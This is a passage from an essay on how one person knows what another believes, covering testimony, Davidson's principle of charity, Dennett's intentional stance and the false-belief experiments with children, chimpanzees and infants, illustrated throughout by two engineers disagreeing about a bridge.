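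These philosophers mostly discuss emotions and sensations. Max Scheler, an early defender of the perceptual view, wrote of joy in laughter, sorrow in tears and shame in blushing. Spaulding's *On Direct Social Perception* treats as a separate question which kinds of mental state people can form basic perceptual beliefs about. Beliefs seem unlikely to qualify, because they have no typical look. If Lena thinks the bridge is unsafe, what she does depends on what else she thinks and wants. She might close it, write to the minister, take a longer way home or say nothing for fear of losing a client.

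Doubt is a better candidate. Westfall discusses Susanna Siegel's example of a traveller who meets people who often make a facial expression she does not recognise. Over time she learns that it expresses doubt. Siegel suggests that the traveller's visual experience comes to represent doubt, while Westfall thinks the difference may lie in the traveller's attention, thoughts and feelings. Either way, the traveller can now tell by looking that someone is doubtful.

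Suppose Lena makes a doubtful face when the contractor tells a meeting that the bridge will last another thirty years. Ravi may well see that she doubts something. But he has to work out what she doubts from what the contractor said, and that may not tell him what she believes instead. She may think the bridge is safe now but will need replacing in twenty years.

It may not matter much whether we call this seeing or inferring. *Theory theory and the direct perception of mental states* distinguishes a strong and a weak reading of the claim that people perceive mental states, and argues that theory-theory is compatible with at least one of them. *Inferentialism and our knowledge of others' minds* argues that knowledge of other minds is not always inferential, even if theory-theory is right about the mechanism behind it. If Lena closes bridges only when she thinks they are unsafe, Ravi can learn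 what she thinks by watching her close this one, whether or not he infers it. Her cautious reports don't depend on her opinion in that way.

McDowell's view might seem to allow Ravi to know that she believes the bridge is unsafe if the report really expresses that belief, even though he could not tell it from a report that didn't. Parrott (2025) defends a view of this kind in *Expression, testimony, and other minds*. He points out that Sue can express her frustration only if she is frustrated, so behaviour that really expresses a mental state is conclusive evidence for it. Liars and actors only imitate such behaviour.

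Parrott uses the example of pigeons that recognise wasps to explain how people can respond to genuine expressions when imitations look the same. Harmless hoverflies have evolved to look like wasps, which protects them only because pigeons can recognise wasps. We should therefore describe the pigeons' ability as recognising wasps, even though hoverflies sometimes fool them. Similarly, lying works only because people can recognise sincere speech.

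But an engineer who writes a cautious report about a sound bridge is not imitating one who thinks her bridge is unsafe. Both are writing ordinary reports, and neither kind of report exists because of the other. The comparison therefore gives Ravi no reason to think he has a special ability to recognise reports by engineers who think their bridges are unsafe. And if he just says the report expresses Lena's belief that the bridge is unsafe, he is assuming what he needs to show.

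### Being told

Ravi could ask Lena what she thinks. In *Testimony and Other Minds*, Gomes complains that philosophers have ignored this method and tend to write as if perception and inference were the only ways of knowing about other minds, although people mostly find out what others think because others tell them. He argues that testimony is a basic source of such knowledge, meaning that someone can learn what another person thinks by being told, even without any other way of finding out. He doesn't claim that it is the only source, since people also know something about the minds of infants, who can't tell them anything.

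Barry Stroud called it "ludicrous" to explain knowledge of other minds by what people tell us. H. H. Price and Cassam argued that nobody can learn from someone's words without taking them to express thoughts, which requires already knowing that the speaker has a mind. Gomes replies that the hearer must know this but need not have learned it in some other way. On this view, when Priya says that she is tired, her listener learns both that she is tired and that she is the kind of being that can be tired. Gomes compares this to a person who sees a pig in the garden and thereby learns both that the pig is there and that she herself is perceiving something.

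The dispute belongs mostly to the thick problem, and Ravi does not need to settle it. More useful to him is Gomes's argument that without testimony, people would know very little about what others are thinking about, hoping for or picturing. The same is true of beliefs about bridges, which rarely show in anyone's face but are easy to put into words.

Suppose Ravi has learned that Lena drives her children over the bridge, and he is now 36 per cent sure that she thinks it is unsafe. He asks her, and she says that she does. If the probability of her saying this is 0.9 when she believes it and 0.05 when she does not, his confidence rises to 91 per cent. This assumes that whether she drives over the bridge makes no difference to how candid she is. Ravi still has to explain why she drives her children across, and he may want to ask what she thinks the bridge is unsafe for.

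Parrott thinks that Gomes makes testimony too much like perception. When Ravi hears Sue say "I feel frustrated with the Council", she might be telling him how she feels, but she might also be joking, rehearsing a part or quoting someone else. Parrott prefers Richard Moran's "assurance" view, on which a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and the listener has to recognise that she intends to do so. Speakers do not usually announce this intention, so the listener must know of it from something other than testimony. Parrott thinks the listener knows it from the way speakers express themselves. If so, testimony is not a basic source of knowledge about other minds, although people can still learn a great deal from it.

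Moran's view is also a reminder that Lena's report advises the client and does not tell anyone what she believes. Sometimes, though, people tell others things without saying them. In Grice's example, which Parrott mentions, an academic writes a reference for a student, saying only that his English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. Readers understand that the student is no good at philosophy, because a referee would have praised his philosophy if he could. But if Ravi reads Lena's report in the same way, it may count against him, because he would expect her to say so in a report on the bridge's condition if she had thought it unsafe.

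### Insincerity, loose speech and self-ignorance

A direct answer from Lena can mislead Ravi too. Suppose he asks her in front of the client, and she says the bridge is sound. She would be 95 per cent likely to say this if she believed it, but with the client listening, she would be 70 per cent likely to say it even if she didn't. Ravi's confidence that she thinks the bridge is unsafe then falls only from 36 to 29 per cent. How much he learns from her answer depends on how much less likely she would have been to give it if she had thought otherwise, so he would do better to ask her in private.

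She may also be sincere but imprecise. If she says over lunch that the bridge is "a death trap", she may mean only that the footpath is icy. If she says she thinks it is fine, she may mean fine until the next inspection, or that she does not want to discuss it. But Ravi can ask her follow-up questions, which he cannot do with a facial expression or a finished report.

Self-ignorance is harder to deal with. Philosophers usually think that testimony passes on knowledge but does not create it. Gomes accepts this for the sake of argument and imagines a society in which all couples get engaged in private. Other people know about the engagements only from what the couples say, but the couples themselves do not learn of them by being told. Likewise, Lena can pass on knowledge of what she believes only if she has her own way of knowing it.

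Lena usually knows her own opinion, but some theory-theorists, including Gopnik, hold that children learn to attribute mental states to themselves in the same way as to other people. If adults still do this, Lena might misjudge her own opinion just as Ravi might. She might sincerely say that she thinks the bridge is sound, but find a reason to drive the long way round whenever her children are in the car. Her driving might then give Ravi better evidence of what she believes than her statement does.

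Gareth Evans's observation that people answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the subject itself suggests a further difficulty. If Ravi asks Lena whether she believes that the bridge is unsafe, she will probably think about the bridge, and if she had no settled view before, she may form one while she answers. He then learns what she thinks now, but his original claim was about what she thought when she wrote the report. The difficulty is greater if he mentions the photographs when he asks.

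### Whether trust depends on one's own case

If Ravi believes what Lena tells him because he is usually honest with colleagues, he is again arguing from his own case. Philosophers have long disputed whether a hearer needs an argument at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the question as whether testimony is a basic source of justification or reduces to perception, memory and inference. Hume thought that people trust witnesses because they have observed that what witnesses say is usually true. Everett (2000), in *Other voices, other minds*, extends this to the thick problem, arguing that other people say they have minds and that experience gives good reason to think that what certain people say is likely to be true.

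On this view, Ravi needs evidence about Lena's record, but he does not need to start from his own honesty. His own beliefs can still influence how he judges her record. If he counts her statements about bridges as true whenever he agrees with them, he will trust her most on the subjects where they already agree. He could avoid this by comparing her statements with later inspections or load tests, but that would only show that she is a good judge of bridges. To find out whether she says what she thinks, he would do better to compare her stated beliefs with what she does afterwards.

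Tyler Burge holds that a hearer needs no such record. On his view, people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true, provided they understand it and have no stronger reason not to. Parrott asks why this should be the default, given that people joke and quote one another in normal circumstances. Even if Burge is right, a hearer uses his own beliefs to decide what counts as a reason not to accept something. Suppose Lena says, "I think the bridge is sound." Ravi has seen the photographs, which give him a reason to doubt that it is. He may easily treat this as a reason to doubt that she thinks so, as he did with the contractor. But she has not seen the photographs, and what they show about the bearing is no evidence that she is insincere.

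## Interpreting others as mostly right and rational

When Lena says "I think the bridge is sound", Ravi assumes that she means by "sound" what he means by it. If she used the word for bridges that ought to close, she would be agreeing with him that this one should. Several philosophers, most prominently Donald Davidson, argued that Ravi cannot find out what her words mean without assuming that she is right about most things, and he can only judge what is right by his own beliefs. When Ravi treated his opinion as a sample of one, he needed evidence that he and Lena were alike. On Davidson's view, he also uses his beliefs in a way that needs no such evidence, because they are part of the standard he needs to interpret her at all.

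### Meaning and belief together

Later work on this idea builds on W. V. O. Quine's thought experiment of radical translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a translator who faces a completely unknown language and has only the speaker's behaviour and surroundings to go on. Quine advised the translator to suspect a mistranslation before concluding that the speaker is wrong. Stephen Stich's *A Content Theory of Belief* quotes Quine's maxim that startlingly false assertions are "likely to turn on hidden differences in language".

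Davidson turned this into radical interpretation, in which an interpreter looks for a theory that gives the meaning of every sentence in a speaker's language. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he pointed out that the evidence for such a theory cannot include detailed information about what the speaker believes. The interpreter knows at most which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. But a person holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. The interpreter could work out either the meaning or the belief if he knew the other, but he starts out knowing neither.

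Suppose Ravi is working abroad with a foreman whose language nobody has translated. Every morning for 20 days, Ravi asks him "Tolu vek?", repeating a sentence he has overheard. The foreman accepts it on the 9 mornings when the river is high and rejects it on the 11 when it is low. His answers fit both the hypothesis that the sentence means the river is high, which would make him right all 20 times, and the hypothesis that it means the river is low, which would make him wrong all 20 times.

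Davidson's way out is charity, the rule of interpreting people so that most of the beliefs attributed to them come out true and coherent by the interpreter's lights. Ravi therefore chooses the first hypothesis, and writes down:

"Tolu vek" is true, when the foreman says it, if and only if the river is high at that time.

Davidson wanted a theory whose finite set of rules yields a statement like this for every sentence of the language. So Ravi has to divide the sentence into words and check how the foreman uses them in other situations, for example by finding out whether the foreman also calls a tall pile of sand "tolu".

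The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* distinguishes a principle of correspondence from a principle of coherence. Ravi relied on correspondence when he assumed that the foreman was right about the river. He would rely on coherence to find the word for "not". If the foreman accepts "tolu vek na" on exactly the mornings when he rejects "tolu vek", then "na" probably means "not". This inference requires that the foreman does not usually accept a sentence together with its denial.

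Charity still leaves Ravi some choice. If the ford floods whenever the river is high, the sentence might mean that the ford is under water. Further questions might settle this, but Quine thought that rival translations would fit all possible evidence and none of them would be uniquely correct.

Davidson compared the problem with one in decision theory. Accepting a bet does not reveal how likely the bettor thinks he is to win or how much he wants the prize. A theorist has to assume that the bettor's choices are consistent and work out both together. Davidson also argued that a belief is about something only because the believer has many true beliefs about that thing. If the foreman thought that a certain bridge was alive, weighed nothing and connected no two places, it would be hard to say why his thoughts were about a bridge.

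Davidson called the method of interpretation "epistemology seen in the mirror of meaning" (quoted in an epigraph in Malpas's *Davidson's Holism*). An interpreter decides what people mean partly by considering what it would be reasonable for them to believe, and he has to use his own idea of what is reasonable. If this is right, Ravi does not need a survey showing that other people mostly agree with him before he can interpret Lena. Whoever carried out the survey would already have to rely on charity to interpret the answers.

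### Allowing for what the other person has seen

In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity. According to MDWiki's *Richard Grandy*, the rule is that an interpreter should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected with one another and with reality, and should attribute to the speaker the beliefs and desires he thinks he himself would have in the same circumstances, including any mistakes he would have made.

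The two rules can give different answers about Lena. Suppose Ravi knows that she is competent and has read the file, but that she never saw the photographs of the corroded bearing. If he applies charity by making each of her beliefs true wherever he can, he will conclude that she believes the bridge is unsafe, since he thinks this is true and it fits her cautious report. If he applies the principle of humanity, he will remember that he thought the bridge was sound before he saw the photographs. He will then conclude that she believes the same, which he now considers false but which fits her report just as well.

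Davidson need not accept the first attribution. He asked the interpreter to treat a speaker's beliefs, taken together, as true as far as is plausible, which leaves room for mistakes that anyone would make. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, went further and treated charity as a special case of a rule to attribute beliefs and practices that one can explain. In his view, an interpreter following either rule would proceed the same way early in an investigation.

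The foreman's case shows why they later differ. On the first 20 mornings, Ravi knows nothing that would explain an error, so he does best to assume there are none. On the next morning the river is low, but the foreman is indoors, looking at a gauge stuck on a high reading. The foreman accepts "tolu vek" and sends someone to move the pumps away from the bank. Ravi can now explain a mistake about the river, and that mistake also explains the order to move the pumps. He therefore has reason to attribute the mistake to the foreman, rather than preserve the foreman's perfect record by deciding that the sentence had meant "the gauge reads high" all along.

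Applying the principle of humanity is much like simulating Lena, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

### Lewis's constraints

In *Radical interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his history and what causes what in him, and having to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Under Lewis's version of charity, which is close to Grandy's rule, we represent Karl as believing and desiring what we would in his place, assuming that he shares our basic values and our way of learning from evidence. Lewis also required, under a principle of rationalisation, that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of what he does.

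These two principles can settle Karl's attitudes before anyone interprets his language. The interpreter then looks for meanings that make Karl generally truthful and follow from a manageable set of rules. So Lewis, unlike Davidson, does not have to start from the sentences a speaker holds true. On Lewis's account, Lena's habit of driving her children over the bridge bears on what she believes as directly as anything in her report.

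Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that on one reading these principles add nothing, because anything Karl did would confirm them. Ravi could explain Lena's driving as rational by supposing either that she thinks the bridge is sound or that she thinks it is unsafe and enjoys danger. Lewis's charity counts against the second explanation, since few parents in her place would want to expose their children to danger. But Ravi has to hold this view of parents fixed. If he revises it whenever it conflicts with a belief he wants to attribute, he can attribute any belief he likes.

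In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decided that he had treated Karl too much as an isolated case. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17. A faulty calculator in that state also has the number in register 17, even though the state does not have its usual effects there. Similarly, what Karl believes depends on the scheme that best interprets people in general, not on the one that would best fit him alone. If several schemes tie for best and conflict about Karl, what he believes is to that extent indeterminate.

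### What someone ought to believe

Daniel Dennett, who also proposed a way to test whether an animal attributes beliefs, gave a rule that applies even to creatures without language. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls it the intentional strategy, or taking the intentional stance. The strategy is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. He applied it to people, clams and chess-playing computers, and philosophers have since made similar arguments about large language models.

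Dennett's working rule is to assume that the target believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. He guessed that this would cover at least nine tenths of a person's beliefs, if anyone could count them. A false belief needs a special account of how it arose, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, someone who wrongly thinks there is a snake on a barstool may rightly believe that he is sitting in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

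Since the photographs have not been available to Lena, this rule gives Ravi no reason to attribute to her any belief that only they support. But if he thinks the load figures in her file already show that the bridge is unsafe, he should attribute that belief to her unless he knows of something that would have misled her. Dennett's rule is a general form of the earlier inference, "it is plainly true and she has seen the evidence". Ravi still has to be right about the load figures.

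He also has to be right about what she could have worked out from them. Dennett starts by assuming that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and lowers his expectations as necessary. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, tests this ideal with the case of Oscar, an engineer who has to stop any operation at his factory that might cause an explosion. After an explosion, an expert tells a board of inquiry that Oscar's data entailed a certain equation, which every competent safety engineer recognises as a sign of danger. But the expert's claim relies on a theorem that a mathematician proved six months after the accident. An ideal reasoner with Oscar's data would have believed the equation, but it would be absurd to say that Oscar did.

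Stich thinks that people lower their expectations much more readily than Dennett suggests. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, he assumes that the boy is still bad at sums, rather than wondering whether the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. But Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes, cannot excuse himself by saying that he remembered the instruction, saw the light, and never thought of giving the order. Stich concludes that we measure other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal. We readily accept that someone has made a mistake if we can imagine making it ourselves, and otherwise look for a hidden belief or motive behind it.

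Dennett can reply that he always meant to lower the ideal, and he does allow for what people learn about ordinary human failings. Stich also objects that often nobody knows what it would mean to say that someone ought to have a belief. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right or only that there is food there. Similarly, if two competent engineers can reach different verdicts from the same load figures, Ravi cannot work out Lena's verdict by asking what she ought to have concluded.

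### Comparing another person's belief with one's own

Stich's own proposal in *A Content Theory of Belief* is that every belief attribution compares the target with the person making it. When Ravi says "Lena believes that the bridge is unsafe", he briefly acts out an assertion that the bridge is unsafe. He claims that Lena is in a state similar to the one that would typically lie behind that assertion if he had made it in earnest. The states can be similar in several ways:

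- They may have similar causes and effects, for example by leading both people to avoid the bridge.
- They may belong to similar networks of other beliefs, for example about loads and corrosion.
- The words that the two people would use to express them may refer to the same things.

Stich thinks context determines which kinds of similarity count and how much of each is enough. His best example is Mrs T, who once believed that an assassin had killed President McKinley but gradually loses nearly all her other memories. As the surrounding beliefs disappear, it becomes less and less clear that she still believes this, and there is no natural point at which she stops. But suppose she thinks her husband is receiving painful shocks. She learns that she can stop them by pressing a red button if an assassin killed McKinley and a green one if not. If she rushes to the red button, it is hard not to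 say that she does so because she believes McKinley was murdered.

Attributions to animals are indeterminate for similar reasons. When a squirrel runs up an oak and a dog called Fido barks at the foot of the tree, people naturally say that Fido believes the squirrel is in the tree. But Fido might treat a mechanical squirrel the same way, and he knows little about the difference between animals and machines, so it seems less clear that he has a belief about a squirrel. Stich argues that the sentences people use to describe Fido's state fit it only roughly, and fit it even less well in contexts where the differences between Fido and people matter more.

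Lena is so much like Ravi that this causes only a little trouble. Suppose she thinks the bridge falls short of the required safety margin but will stand for decades. She may count as sharing Ravi's belief when the question is whether the bridge meets the standard, but may not when the question is whether to close it today.

Even if Stich is right, Ravi's belief that the bridge is unsafe is no evidence that Lena believes it. Ravi uses his own mind to specify the belief he is attributing, but he doesn't need to hold that belief himself. He could just as easily imagine asserting that the bridge is sound and claim that Lena is in a state like the one behind that assertion. He still needs evidence about Lena to know what she believes.

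### General agreement and this bridge

Charity requires Ravi to interpret Lena as agreeing with him about most things, but that agreement can consist almost entirely of commonplace beliefs. So he can't conclude from charity alone that she probably agrees with him about the bridge.

Suppose Ravi could compare 10,000 of his beliefs about bridges with Lena's. Of these, 9,900 are beliefs such as that bridges carry loads and that steel can rust, and the two agree on all of them. The other 100 are professional judgements about particular bridges, and they agree on only 50. They therefore agree on 99.5 per cent of the beliefs overall, but on only half of the judgements like the one in question. The overall agreement is high enough for Ravi to understand Lena well, but he can't infer from it whether they agree about this bridge.

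So charity supports Ravi's assumptions, when he reads the report, that Lena is writing about the bridge, that her words mean roughly what his do, and that she gives reasons for her recommendations. It does not support his claim that she thinks the bridge is unsafe, because he would need the same general agreement with her to interpret her as thinking it safe.

### Whether charity hides disagreement

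If Lena tells Ravi that a bridge is sound, he can interpret her as right by taking her to mean sound for cars, which he believes too. They would then agree about the bridge and differ only in how they use the word. This interpretation is sometimes correct, but he can check it against what she has said about other bridges. If she has refused to call some of them sound because they could carry cars but not lorries, the interpretation makes her wrong about those bridges. It would be simpler to conclude that she uses the word as he does and disagrees with him about this bridge.

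Davidson would add that they could disagree about the bridge only if they agreed about much else, such as which structure they are discussing and what a load is. This is a good reply to the complaint that charity makes disagreement impossible. But the argument doesn't limit how many professional judgements they can disagree about, so Ravi should not treat each disagreement he finds as a sign of misinterpretation.

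Davidson denied, however, that people could differ completely in how they conceive of the world. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that he equated different conceptual schemes with languages that cannot be translated into one another. As Stich summarises the argument, if we can translate what people say, their scheme is not radically different from ours, and if we cannot, we have no grounds for thinking they are speaking or have beliefs.

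*Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* suggests the objection that this confuses having reason to think a community speaks a language with the community actually speaking one. Stich makes the objection persuasive by describing a line of people that starts with us and ends with someone whose beliefs we cannot express, though each person has beliefs much like those of the next. It would be strange if people stopped having beliefs at some point along the line, especially since those at the far end might understand the world better than we do. If the objection is right, a failure of charity may show only that an interpreter has reached his own limits. This matters little for Lena, whose language and training are so close to Ravi's that he is more likely to overlook a disagreement with her than to find her unintelligible.

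### "Nobody could believe that"

When the contractor called the bridge perfectly safe, Ravi said that nobody could believe that and concluded that the contractor was insincere. Quine's maxim suggests that if a remark seems absurdly false, Ravi may have misunderstood it. The contractor may have meant that the bridge met the standard in force when he built it, which could be true. The principle of humanity suggests asking what the contractor has seen that might lead him to believe the bridge is safe. Ravi should check both possibilities before accusing him of lying.

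Some beliefs are harder to attribute to people. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist Dennett knew to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when he heard that they are not. Dennett thinks the man could really have believed they were, but that we would need to hear more of the story before accepting that he did.

Stich explains why a strange belief is easier to understand when we know more of the beliefs around it. According to the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard, the Nuer people believe that a cucumber used in certain rituals is an ox. When we try to imagine someone saying this in earnest, the easiest person to imagine is one who has lost his reason. First-year philosophy students react the same way to Bishop Berkeley's belief that tables and chairs consist of ideas. After a good course on Berkeley, most of them no longer think he was mad, because they can imagine holding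 the other beliefs that made this one reasonable to him. So a reader who says that nobody could believe something may only be unable, for now, to imagine the other beliefs that would go with it.

Stich admits that this does not fully remove the difficulty. The more of the surrounding beliefs one has to change, the less clear it is that "a cucumber is an ox" correctly describes what the Nuer believe. In such cases, he recommends using their own words for the belief and describing how it fits into their practices and other beliefs. An interpreter who does this may remain unsure exactly what they believe without having any reason to call them insincere.

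The contractor may still be lying. Dennett points out that we rightly doubt a man who says he didn't know a gun was loaded if he was awake and present while someone loaded it. If the contractor was standing beside the bearing when a colleague photographed the corrosion, Ravi has a similar reason to doubt that the contractor thinks the bridge is perfectly safe. The site records can show whether the contractor was there, but how obvious the danger seems to Ravi himself cannot.

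## The false-belief test as a standard for attributing belief

When Ravi says that Lena thinks the bridge is unsafe, he may have worked out her opinion or only repeated his own. If she agrees with him, he is right either way, so being right does not show which he did. Some psychologists faced the same problem in the late 1970s, when they wanted to find out whether chimpanzees attribute mental states. They solved it by testing subjects on cases in which the other individual is mistaken.

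### Why true beliefs are no test

Premack and Woodruff (1978) defined a theory of mind as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them helps to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videos of a person in a cage trying to get bananas that were overhead, outside the bars, behind a box, or behind a box full of cement blocks. Her trainer paused each video near the end, gave her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room so that he could not give her hints. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. She made all three mistakes on the problem with the box of cement blocks, which a chimpanzee might be strong enough to move without emptying it.

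Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah believed the person wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. But they also considered that Sarah might have imagined herself in the cage and chosen what she would do, which they called empathy. They proposed to distinguish the two explanations by changing the person in the cage. If Sarah still chose the same photographs, that would favour empathy.

Several philosophers, including Dennett, thought that even empathy might credit Sarah with too much. According to The Open University, they independently pointed out that she might just have been solving the problem herself, without understanding what the person was trying to do. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, illustrate the difficulty with an animal that knows there is chocolate in a basket and watches another animal search for food. The first animal may expect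 the other to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there. Its prediction will be correct even if it has no idea that the other animal has beliefs.

Dennett's solution was to have the subject predict an action that will fail because the agent has a false belief. If the chocolate is no longer in the basket but the searcher thinks it is, an animal that considers only where the chocolate is will predict the wrong action. Hedger and Fabricius (2011), in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, note that Gilbert Harman made a similar suggestion in the same year, and that Davidson had already argued in 1975 that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. The test does not depend on Davidson's claim, which implies that an animal unable to understand error has no beliefs of its own.

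Ravi thinks the belief he attributes to Lena is true, so his attribution alone gives no more evidence that he has considered her mind than Sarah's photographs did.

### The test with children

Wimmer and Perner (1983) turned Dennett's suggestion into a test for children. Children aged three to nine watched two scenes in which a character put an object somewhere and left, and the object was then moved without his knowledge. They had to point to where he would look for it when he came back. None of the three- to four-year-olds chose the original place in both scenes, but 57 per cent of four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of six- to nine-year-olds did. Forgetting explains few of the mistakes, since four- to six-year-olds had forgotten the original place in only about 20 per cent of the cases where they answered wrongly.

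In the next part of the scenes, the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to deceive a rival about it. Because he was mistaken about the location, he would send the friend to the empty place and the rival, by accident, to the right one. Children who had correctly said where he would search also predicted this 85 per cent of the time, whatever their age. They seemed to have attributed a belief to him and used it to predict what he would do for different purposes.

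Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used a simpler version that has since become standard. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves it to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. To pass, a child has to point to the basket. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child followed the story.

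All the children answered these two control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 preschool children passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 older children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. The autistic children had a higher average mental age than the children with Down's syndrome, so low general ability does not explain the result.

The 16 autistic children who failed pointed to Anne's box on the first trial, when the marble was there. On the second trial the marble ended up in a third possible location, the experimenter's pocket, and they pointed to the pocket. They were therefore following the marble, not favoring the box. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that these children did not appreciate the difference between their own knowledge and the doll's. The children may have projected their own belief onto Sally, or they may have said where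 the marble was without considering her beliefs. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in both, the answer depends on what the child believes and not on what Sally has seen.

Young children have the same trouble with their own past beliefs. In another version of the test, a child sees a tube of Smarties, says that there are sweets inside, and then finds a pencil. When the experimenter asks what the child thought was in the tube before it was opened, younger children, including many three-year-olds, typically fail to acknowledge their mistake. A person can use his earlier beliefs as a guide to someone else's only if he can distinguish them from what he believes now. Ravi, for example, has to remember that he thought the bridge was sound a month ago.

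*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 591 conditions from 178 studies of false-belief tests. Children went from performing worse than chance to better than chance during the preschool years, in every country and on every main version of the test. The younger children consistently chose the object's real location, since guessing between two places would have made them right half the time. According to Hedger and Fabricius, the analysis found that half of children pass at three years and eight months, and that no change researchers made to the test brought children of three years and five months up to chance. Wellman and colleagues therefore concluded that children's understanding of belief really changes, and that the younger ones do not fail merely because the test is confusing.

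### What passing and failing show

Bloom and German object that a child needs more than a theory of mind to pass the false-belief test. The child must follow two characters, remember both locations, realise that Sally did not see the marble move, understand that the question is about where she will look, not where she should, and resist the more obvious answer. Three-year-olds often fail similar tests that do not involve beliefs. In one, somebody photographs a scene and then rearranges it, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Older autistic children pass this test but fail the one about Sally, which suggests that they have a specific difficulty with belief. Three-year-olds fail both, so one cannot draw that conclusion about them.

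Bloom and German's other objection is that understanding minds involves much more than understanding false beliefs. In a study by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, and later asked a parent to get it. The children named the toy and pointed to the shelf more often if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Children of that age can also pretend, copy an action that an adult tried and failed to complete, and follow another person's gaze. Three-year-olds who fail the test are far better at conversation and pretend play than older autistic children who fail it, so the test cannot measure everything involved in understanding minds. Bloom and German still think that passing is informative even if failing is not, and that a chimpanzee passing would be "big news".

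Passing the false-belief test may be weaker evidence that a child understands belief than it first seemed. Hedger and Fabricius argue that many four- and five-year-olds pass by applying two rules that do not mention belief: a person who cannot see something does not know about it, and a person who does not know gets it wrong. Since the Sally–Anne story offers only one wrong place to look, a child who follows these rules will predict that Sally looks there. The children in Ruffman's bead experiment, who said that an ignorant adult would name the wrong colour, seem to have reasoned similarly.

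Such a child should give the wrong answer when the other person's belief is true. In one experiment, a boy called Maxi watches his mother put his chocolate in one cupboard and then move it to another. He goes out to play, and nobody touches the chocolate while he is gone. A child using the two rules will reason that Maxi cannot see the chocolate when he returns, so he does not know where it is and will look in the empty cupboard. William Fabricius and colleagues predicted that three-year-olds would pass such tests by simply saying where the object was, that four- and five-year-olds would fail, and that six-year-olds would pass because they understood belief. They found roughly this pattern in 108 children. In other experiments, they added an irrelevant third option to the false-belief test, and many children who had passed the ordinary version chose that option. Hedger and Fabricius estimate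 that only about 35 per cent of children understand belief when they turn five, although 75 per cent pass the usual test.

Even the result about deception fits their account, because a child who expects the character to get everything wrong will expect him to send his friend to the empty place and to fail to deceive his rival.

Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, reply that older children fail the true-belief question because of how they interpret it, and that they pass when researchers modify the task. A five-year-old who has just seen Maxi watch the chocolate go into the cupboard may think the question too easy to be sincere. In 2003, Perner and Horn had found no support for the two rules using a simpler three-option task, although Fabricius later failed to replicate their result. It is therefore uncertain how many children pass the false-belief test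 by using the two rules. But if some do, an answer that differs from the child's own view of the facts is not enough to show that the child is following the other person's view. The child's answer should also match their own view when the other person has seen the same things.

### Infants

Infants cannot answer questions about Sally, so researchers measure where they look and for how long. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes an influential experiment that Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published in 2005. Fifteen-month-olds saw an actor leave a toy in one place, and the toy then moved to another while she was away. The infants looked longer when she searched in the new place than when she searched in the old one. Because infants tend to look longer at unexpected events, Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants had expected her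 to act on her false belief. If they were right, children are sensitive to false beliefs more than two years before half of them pass the standard test.

Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported similar success in 2007 with 25-month-olds, using anticipatory looking, a measure of where a child looks just before an actor reaches for something. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate this in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, first with 48 two- to three-year-olds and then with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, tested 160 toddlers with the original videos in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. Only about half the children looked towards the place where the actor was about to reach,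 even in simple trials where they did not need to consider her beliefs. This result counts against the method more than against the claim about toddlers, because a child who doesn't anticipate the reach provides no evidence about what beliefs they attribute.

The large ManyBabies 2 collaboration then tried an easier task. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people look in different places depending on whether an agent knows where something is. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. Toddlers in pilot studies had, however, anticipated simple goal-directed actions. The researchers left open whether toddlers cannot distinguish knowledge from ignorance, or whether they can but the task did not show it.

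These replications do not refute the 2005 experiment, because they all used anticipatory looking rather than Onishi and Baillargeon's measure, and ManyBabies 2 did not test false beliefs. However, several attempts to confirm with a related method that infants attribute false beliefs have failed, so it would be unwise to rely on infant studies as evidence that people have this ability from the start of life.

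### Rules about behaviour and the blindfold tests

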